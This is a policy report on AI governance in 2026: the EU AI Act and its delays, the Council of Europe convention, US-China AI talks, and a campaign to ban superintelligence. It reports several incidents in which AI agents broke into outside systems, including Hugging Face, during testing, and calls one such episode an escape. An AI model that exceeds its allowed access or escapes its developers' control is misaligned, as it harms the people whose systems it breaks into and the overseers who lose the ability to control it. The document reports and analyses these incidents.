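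An AI treaty would have to include both the United States and China while they were still rivals. China would want assurance that the United States could not use inspections to find targets for new export controls. The United States would want to keep its existing controls until it trusted the inspections. The two governments could start by sharing information about smugglers who supply chips to criminals or to states under UN sanctions, since neither government wants those buyers to have them. That would give their officials some practice in tracing chips together without requiring either country to give up an advantage over the other.

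## The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for selling AI in Europe, wherever the developer is based. It is an EU regulation, so it applies in all 27 member states. The European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments (at least 55% of the states, with at least 65% of the population) can adopt such a law, and it binds even the states that voted against it. A country can withdraw from it only by leaving the Union.

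The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU with 46 member states, adopted a treaty called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It binds only the states that ratify it and carries no penalties. Neither the convention nor the AI Act limits how capable an AI system may become, but the AI Act already gives one authority the power to examine frontier models and remove them from a large market.

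### What model developers must do

The Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Under European Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Since August 2025, their developers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

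The Act places heavier duties on developers of the most advanced models because of the models' "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's guidance, these developers must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks.

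That threshold is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. At the speed and utilisation MIRI assumes, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU threshold in about 12 days. The EU allows such a run but asks for tests and paperwork. The Act's notification rule would still be useful for a pause. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that they will cross it, so officials may hear of a large training run before it ends, although they rely on the developer's own count of the computation used.

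### Who enforces the Act

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. But the AI Office also covers systems that a company builds on its own model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It would therefore deal with ChatGPT, while a Spanish authority would normally deal with a Spanish bank's credit-scoring tool.

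The Office's enforcement powers over models began on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that investigators may interview a company's staff and that employees can report violations confidentially.

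The percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million, because below that 3% is less than €15 million. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, but a developer that expected to gain more than that from a breach could treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Exclusion from the market is harder to absorb, because the company loses all its European revenue for as long as the exclusion lasts.

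The AI Office is limited more by staff than by legal powers. Before those powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. AP reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. They have to cover American, Chinese and European developers, who know their own models far better than any inspector does.

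### The first requests for information

Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. He describes its supervision until then as very cooperative.

One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, Mondaq reports. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). A request must state its legal basis, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. If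 the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

The break-in at Hugging Face, and three intrusions by Anthropic's models during tests, gave the Office its first hard case. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) quotes officials as saying that both companies had told the Commission about incidents before they became public. They also handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the Act's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

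On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had since changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that information requests always come first and that investigations can follow.

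Three months after gaining its powers, the regulator was still trying to establish basic facts about events in July. Several research and campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and scientists including Stuart Russell have signed an open letter asking EU leaders for stronger enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their complaint that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the amount of computation used, and to impose fines and removal from the market if necessary. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules, but the Commission's difficulty in counting the incidents supports the complaint.

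### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say this exemption covers the summer's tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act applies to them. OpenAI has a particularly good argument for exemption because it never meant to release the model chiefly responsible for the break-in.

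The Commission could argue that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and that agents that break into another company's servers are no longer confined to the laboratory. But the Act uses that phrase for trials of a product in its intended setting, such as a hospital, and a court might not apply it to an accident. The Commission's position is stronger if the developer was testing a model it already sold, because the duty to manage a systemic risk continues when the model goes back into a test environment. The Commission can also ask whether weaknesses found in the tests affect products on sale in Europe.

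The EU would also have little to withhold from a company that trained a model in Texas and used it only for its own research, even if the model was more dangerous than any on the market.

### Why foreign developers comply

Companies outside Europe follow the Act because they want European customers. They often apply its rules everywhere, since it costs less to test one model thoroughly than to maintain a separate version for Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". People in Brazil or Kenya then benefit from safety tests their own governments never required.

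In July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to sign the Commission's code of practice, a voluntary document describing how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

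Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. The following year, its licence for Llama 4 denied companies based in the EU the right to use the multimodal models directly. Withholding a product is usually a poor response to a testing requirement, but it would be more attractive if the EU demanded a halt to development.

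Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns a profit of 100 a year, of which 20 comes from the EU. It will accept a testing rule that costs 5. If the EU made access to its market conditional on ending large training runs worldwide, and the developer expected that to cost 40, it would do better to leave and lose 20. If other countries joined, and the markets imposing the condition together accounted for more than 40 of its profit, it would do better to stop training, so Barrett's point about participation in trade restrictions applies here too. But a company that expects superintelligence to multiply its profits would put the cost of stopping much higher than 40, perhaps above the value of all its present business.

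If the European Union excluded a leading American developer, the United States could retaliate by withholding chips or AI models. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. European data centres depend on American chips, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models cut off customers everywhere.

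This helps to explain why the EU is also looking for an international agreement, since a common rule would spare it from imposing its own on companies based elsewhere. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that Virkkunen is raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the UN. In November 2026 the European Parliament called for a non-proliferation agreement on AI.

### What the Omnibus postponed

Critics attacked the Act's timetable before most of the Act applied. The EU amended the timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for many high-risk systems were due to begin. These systems are used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit, education, policing and medical devices. The table draws on Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and the Act's original timetable.

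| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to fine developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on output from generative systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
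| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus left the rules on frontier models almost untouched. It also added a ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

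The delay for high-risk systems could extend beyond the new start dates. According to Legal 500, a system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore keep using recruitment software that reached the market in November 2027, and the developer might never have to meet the new requirements for it. Systems meant for public authorities face stricter terms. The original timetable had the same exception, but the Omnibus gives companies 16 more months to use it, or 12 for AI in regulated products.

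### Who asked for the delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to delay the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems by two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule that August.

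Governments and senior politicians took up the part about high-risk systems. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had already called for a pause in June, and Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, did so in September. That month Virkkunen still opposed a delay, insisting that standards and national authorities had to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. The French and German leaders backed a delay on 18 November, and the Commission proposed the Omnibus the next day.

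Pressure from the US government is well documented, but its effect is harder to measure. Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI rules at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Trump's threats in August mainly targeted digital taxes and EU laws on online platforms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers in Brussels on 24 November that looser digital rules could bring them lower steel tariffs, but the Commission had already published its proposal by then. The White House may have made European leaders more willing to give way, but European companies wanted the delay for their own reasons.

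Opponents included 127 civil society groups and trade unions, which protested in November 2025 against the wider package of digital changes that included the proposal. They argued that people who lost a job or a loan because of a faulty system would have to wait longer for protection. Few members of the European Parliament sided with them on the dates. On 26 March 2026 the Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The Commission had proposed to tie the start of the duties to the completion of standards, but the Parliament wanted fixed dates, and the final law has them. Negotiators for the Parliament and the governments reached a deal on 7 May.

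In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, added up the tech industry's entries in the EU's lobbying register. They found annual spending of €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023, and the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than six times the AI Office's staff before its expansion. Large tech companies met Commission officials or members of the Parliament about three times a day on average in the first half of 2025, according to published meeting records. Companies report their own spending, and the figures cover lobbying on all EU digital laws, so spending on the Omnibus can't be determined from them.

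### Was the delay justified?

The first argument for delay is that the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to ensure accuracy, human oversight and good data, but leaves the technical details to European standards. A company that follows those standards is presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and many governments were late choosing authorities to enforce the rules. The recitals of the Omnibus give both delays as reasons for the new dates. Without standards, each company would have had to work out for itself what the law required, and might have had to redo the work later.

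Smaller firms would have found this hardest. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system, which the Act requires for high-risk AI, would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A start-up with ten employees may not be able to afford that.

Critics reply, with good reason, that companies knew the dates from 2024, that the Act allows the Commission to write its own specifications when standards are late, and that the EU could have given small firms more time without giving it to large ones. Industry also helped write the late standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that more than half of the members of the main standards committee came from companies and consultancies. That doesn't prove that anyone worked slowly on purpose, but it means that some of those responsible for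 the late standards were on the side that benefited from the extra time.

On balance, the missing standards justified some delay for high-risk systems, though not necessarily 16 months for everyone. Industry seems to have influenced how long the delay was and whom it covered, but it did not get the two years it had asked for or any delay for general-purpose models.

A pause written into EU law would face the same risk. The EU could loosen it for all 27 member countries at once, through the same procedure that made it binding, before officials had enforced it against anyone. Under most treaties, by contrast, a state that objects to an amendment can refuse to be bound by it.

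### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on 17 May 2024. Its 46 member states negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. China did not take part.

The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must take legal or other measures that reflect how severe and likely a risk is, and must protect the integrity of elections, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. People whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must have a way to complain. The provision closest to a pause requires each party to consider, and decide for itself, whether it needs a moratorium or ban on particular uses that it judges incompatible with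 human rights.

The convention's duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, as SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* explains. For other companies, a government can either apply the convention's rules or deal with the risks in some other way, a flexibility the United States had pressed for. Two parties can therefore treat the same AI developer very differently and both comply.

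The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. A government could therefore run a secret programme to build superintelligence without breaching the convention's own duties. The AI Act has a similar exemption, because EU states remain responsible for their own national security. A pause could not allow either exemption, since rival governments would fear military programmes most.

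The convention is slightly stricter than the Act on research. It also exempts work on systems not yet in use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An escape like the one in July might meet that condition if the agents took personal data.

The convention's enforcement is weak. Parties report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and parties are to settle disputes by negotiation. The convention provides for no foreign inspectors or fines, so a government that ignored it would mostly risk embarrassment.

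The EU, the United States, Britain and Israel were among the first to sign the Council of Europe convention, in September 2024. Canada, Japan and Ukraine followed in 2025, and Armenia in January 2026, according to Report's *Armenia signs CoE's AI convention* (2026). The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. Ratification by a small state such as Andorra counts as much as ratification by France. No state had ratified the convention a year after it opened for signature, and it is unclear whether it had five ratifications by late 2026. The European Parliament approved the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, which left the final decision to the member governments.

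States can make a framework treaty stricter by adding protocols. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did not limit any chemical, but the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. A protocol on frontier AI could build on the Council of Europe's convention in the same way, but its drafters would have to bring in China and renegotiate the exemptions for defence and national security.

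## The talks between the United States and China in 2026

President Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and their governments discussed AI around each meeting. Both governments say they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. American officials have announced further points of agreement, but the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention them. Neither side's account includes a limit on training models, so companies in both countries can develop AI as fast as before.

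| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Exchange on testing models | Expected, according to the Treasury secretary | Not in the Shenzhen statement |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in November, according to the Treasury secretary | Only that AI in general should stay under human control |
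| "Joint guardrails" | Agreed in November, according to Trump | Only that the two countries should coordinate on safety risks |

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the affirmation in their official summaries, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

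### Beijing in May

Most public information about AI at the Beijing summit comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who manages the relationship with China on AI. He told CNBC that the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, and that he doubted China would be talking if it were ahead. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quotes him as saying that the United States would put in its own "best practices" and values and "roll those out to the world".

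The talks in Beijing produced no known joint text on AI. The results were more definite in trade, where the two governments chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

### Washington in September

The weeks before Xi's visit to Washington were tense. On 8 September American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (units of text and other data) from American models, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Training a model on another model's output is called distillation, which Bessent told a House committee was "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

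After Xi's visit ended on 25 September, the two governments published separate statements. The American one was a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it announced a channel for incidents and a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November. China's foreign ministry listed both the dialogue and the channel in an eight-point consensus the next day.

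The two governments differ over what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. The Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording and that all parties could "seek consensus", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This is partly a courtesy to Trump, who dislikes the word "artificial". But if the governments have not agreed on a name, they probably have not agreed on which incidents the channel covers either.

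The day after Xi left, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### Bessent's speech in New York

On 10 November, nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described the American plans to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and methods for keeping human judgement in command. The governments would also use the dialogue to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences.

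The speech stated only what one government expected. An exchange on testing would be valuable, because two countries that measure dangerous abilities differently will struggle to agree on a limit. It would also be delicate, because a good test of whether a model can break into computers contains working examples of how to do it. Each side would have to decide how much to show a rival it accuses of hacking.

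It is unclear whether officials have held a separate session of the dialogue since September. The Korea Times suggested at the time that the promised "next exchange" might mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen.

### Shenzhen on 19 November

Trump and Xi met during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It does not mention the dialogue, the channel, testing or military decisions. The two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for their relationship as a whole, but the Chinese foreign ministry gave no details or timetable, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp,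 China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

The American account came the next day, when Trump told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that this was a change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

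Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions in a CNBC interview, where he described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision to start an attack, after which software could choose the targets.

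*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. An officer could be "involved" by studying the evidence for an hour or by having ten seconds to approve a list. An outside observer could not tell which, because the difference lies in software settings and staff training. A government could also comply fully while continuing to make its military AI more capable.

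The 2024 understanding covered less than the 2026 one on military AI, but it is better documented because both governments wrote it down. VOA found no mention of the 2026 understanding in any written statement from the talks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", so the leaders could have put the understanding on military AI in writing too. The simplest explanation is that Trump and Xi agreed in conversation on a principle that their officials had not negotiated.

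### Why Washington refuses to slow down

The American government mainly fears falling behind. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said in September, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He argued that America's defences would not matter if China got far ahead in AI. After Shenzhen he added that a technological lead was the best protection against dangerous Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. He also worries that the largest American laboratories would shape any regulation to keep out competitors.

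The claim that China won't pause is a good reason for the United States not to pause alone, but it isn't an objection to a pause that binds both countries and that each can check. Bessent's claim that the winner takes everything is harder to answer because it implies a very large G in the compliance condition. A government that believes this will distrust any pause, even one its rival has signed.

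Bessent's remark about China's motives supports the same conclusion. If China negotiates only because it is behind, the United States should extend its lead before discussing limits. But a country that falls far enough behind may decide that the talks are meant to keep it behind.

### Why Beijing doesn't offer a pause

Chinese officials talk less than American officials about winning the AI race. Xi has said publicly that governments should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, which is compatible with developing it quickly. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China also said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries from doing so. The foreign ministry repeated its objection to such groups in November, after the San Francisco Declaration.

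American chip policy strengthens Beijing's suspicion. The new US rule on renting advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, told the newspaper that Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

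A pause could look like a stronger form of the same arrangement. Trump says the United States is first and China second, and a halt would freeze that order. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and was pushing ahead for that reason. He does not speak for the government, but his argument explains why Beijing would probably want something in return for a halt, such as access to chips.

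However, Beijing is considering some restrictions at home. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. Such limits would keep a dangerous model off the market, but its developer could continue to train it.

### What the incident channel would carry

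A warning channel is the most practical result of the talks, but the governments have announced little more than its existence. InfoCom reported that in September the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify an alert, or what information the two sides would share. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

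Lee studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Hedlin researches AI policy. They think a more basic problem is that companies in neither country now give their governments the information the channel would need.

No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but it does not require them to report these problems to a regulator and sets no deadlines. A new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator and cannot make companies adopt them.

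The Chinese government can demand information much more easily. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, recently required developers to test their models for safety, make them traceable and protect them against loss of control. According to Lee and Hedlin, however, some of the agencies in charge lack the expertise to assess what companies tell them.

| | United States | China |
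|---|---|---|
| Specialised government testing body | CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | None |
| Who supervises developers | No federal regulator for frontier AI | The internet regulator, two ministries, the state planning commission and others |
| Power over companies | Few binding duties | Broad |
| Main weakness | Too little money and no duty to report incidents | Experts often work in private institutes that cannot demand access to models |

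CAISI has an annual budget of only $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. The budgets are not directly comparable, because the British institute also tests American models, but they show how little the United States spends on checking an industry that it considers decisive for national security. China has no obvious counterpart to CAISI. If American testers wanted to compare methods with China, they might need to meet several agencies and an institute with no official authority.

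Lee and Hedlin want the US government to require testing of frontier models. They also want an industry body or a government agency to choose and pay outside auditors, so that the auditors would not depend on the companies they examine. For China, they suggest that the internet regulator define what companies must report while technical bodies develop the tests. They point to a framework, written by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia, that sorts models into three zones. Developers could publish green models in full and release yellow ones in stages or to approved researchers, but would have to hold back red ones for review.

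### Would the channel have helped in July?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July suggests that reporting laws are necessary but not enough. OpenAI took about a week to trace the attack to its own agents, so even a law requiring a report within an hour of discovery would not have informed Washington any sooner. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have spent that week deciding whether the American government was behind the attack.

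An alert also has to be believed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American AI agents break into a Chinese power company and Beijing puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 40%. Washington sends a message calling it an accident. It would certainly say so if that were true, but it would also say so after nine out of ten deliberate attacks. The chance that the attack was deliberate is then

(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1) = 37.5%.

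The message has hardly changed Beijing's estimate. Suppose that Washington also sends the company's detailed records, and that it could fake them convincingly after only one in ten deliberate attacks.

(0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1) = 6.25%

A denial could therefore prevent a serious mistake if it came with evidence, but is worth little without it. The evidence would have to come from the companies, which strengthens Lee and Hedlin's case. They do not address the risk that detailed records of an escape might show a rival how the model works and which software flaws it used. This risk may make American officials hesitate to send the only material that would be convincing.

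A hotline helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two countries already had a military hotline. Chinese leaders have often withdrawn contact when relations are bad, which is when American officials most want it.

The channel could still be useful. Companies sometimes report incidents voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did to the European Commission before some of this year's became public. An early warning could also help the other country fix a software flaw before a runaway agent reached it. Beijing would not have to trust Washington's intentions to act on such a warning, because its engineers could check the flaw themselves. Such warnings would be a sensible first use of the channel.

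### A first step or a substitute

The best argument for small steps is that officials need practice working together before their governments can verify limits. They have to know whom to call, agree on what counts as an incident, and learn how the other side tests its models. MIRI's phased path to its proposed US–China coalition includes communication channels for the same reason. If the channel also led each government to require reports from its companies, both would gain information that inspectors would later need.

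Nuclear arms control has a good precedent. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that would send each other notices of missile launches. That December they signed a treaty to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and they later used the centres to exchange the data and inspection notices it required. The centres made the treaty easier to carry out, though they did not produce the political will for it.

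There is also historical reason to doubt that talks will lead to limits soon. Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972, and in between the Soviet Union added more than a thousand of them. A nine-year delay would be very long for AI. Talks can also reduce pressure for stronger measures, because a president can answer people who want a treaty, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, by pointing to the next summit. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thinks delay suits China, and said of this year's three summits that Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". He was judging the whole relationship, including trade, but the record on AI fits his description. Each meeting so far has produced a promise of further discussion but no published procedure.

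The talks also depend on the wider relationship between the two countries. The September agreement on AI was part of a package with tariff cuts, and the trade truce runs out in January 2027 unless the two governments extend it again. If the truce collapses, either government could suspend the AI dialogue to show displeasure without giving up much.

So far the evidence supports the sceptics, though six months is a short trial. Actions that require the governments to give something up should show whether the steps are leading anywhere. Examples would be a law requiring American companies to report incidents, or a Chinese testing body with the right to examine any model. Advance notice of a large training run would be stronger evidence, because each government would be telling its rival something it would rather keep secret. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.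 They could most easily announce a starting date for the channel and a list of the incidents it covers.

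## The campaign for a ban in the British, Canadian and German parliaments

Neither the United States nor China has offered to limit AI, so some campaigners have started with legislators in other countries. ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024 and now also works in Canada, Germany and the United States. In September 2026 one of its supporters introduced a bill in the House of Commons to ban superintelligence. The government opposes the bill, although the prime minister has since warned that humans could lose control of AI.

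### How ControlAI recruits legislators

ControlAI's staff write to legislators they have never met and ask for a meeting. They explain why some experts think superintelligence could cause human extinction, then ask the legislator to sign a public statement. Later they ask signatories to speak out and to sponsor debates, amendments and bills.

Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, argues on the forum LessWrong (posting as Andrea, 2026) that governments will make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence only if convinced that it threatens them. Once enough governments fear it as they fear nuclear war, they could pass national bans and negotiate a treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. In terms of the compliance condition, ControlAI is trying to lower G, the gain a government expects from cheating.

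The statement that British legislators sign describes superintelligence as a danger to national and global security. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, but does not demand a ban. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP can sign without opposing the party's policy.

### The British figures

By 5 May 2026, sixteen months after the campaign began, 125 legislators had signed. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, with about three staff working on the British parliament. These figures come from an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. They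 disclose these ties and that ControlAI commented on their draft. Much of their data came from ControlAI.

About 48.5% of the legislators who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Even if all 160 meetings had been with such legislators, they would account for only about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so probably came from legislators who agreed before anyone briefed them or who signed by email. Legislators who accept a meeting are also likely to be more open to the argument than those who ignore the invitation, so the rate would probably fall if ControlAI met with the rest.

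Emails from the public have had less effect. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

Recruitment seems to have slowed. ControlAI counted more than 110 signatories by January 2026, an average of about eight a month since the campaign began, but added only about 15 over the next three or four months. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as more than 125 at the end of July.

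The signatories do not all want the same thing. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities as well as official recognition of the threat. Someone who signs because Britain depends on foreign models might not support a law that restricts British developers.

### From signatures to an amendment

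The first results were two debates in the House of Lords, both of a kind that ends without a vote. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the parliamentary record, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax asked on 8 January 2026 how the government would keep advanced AI controllable, citing a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service. Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

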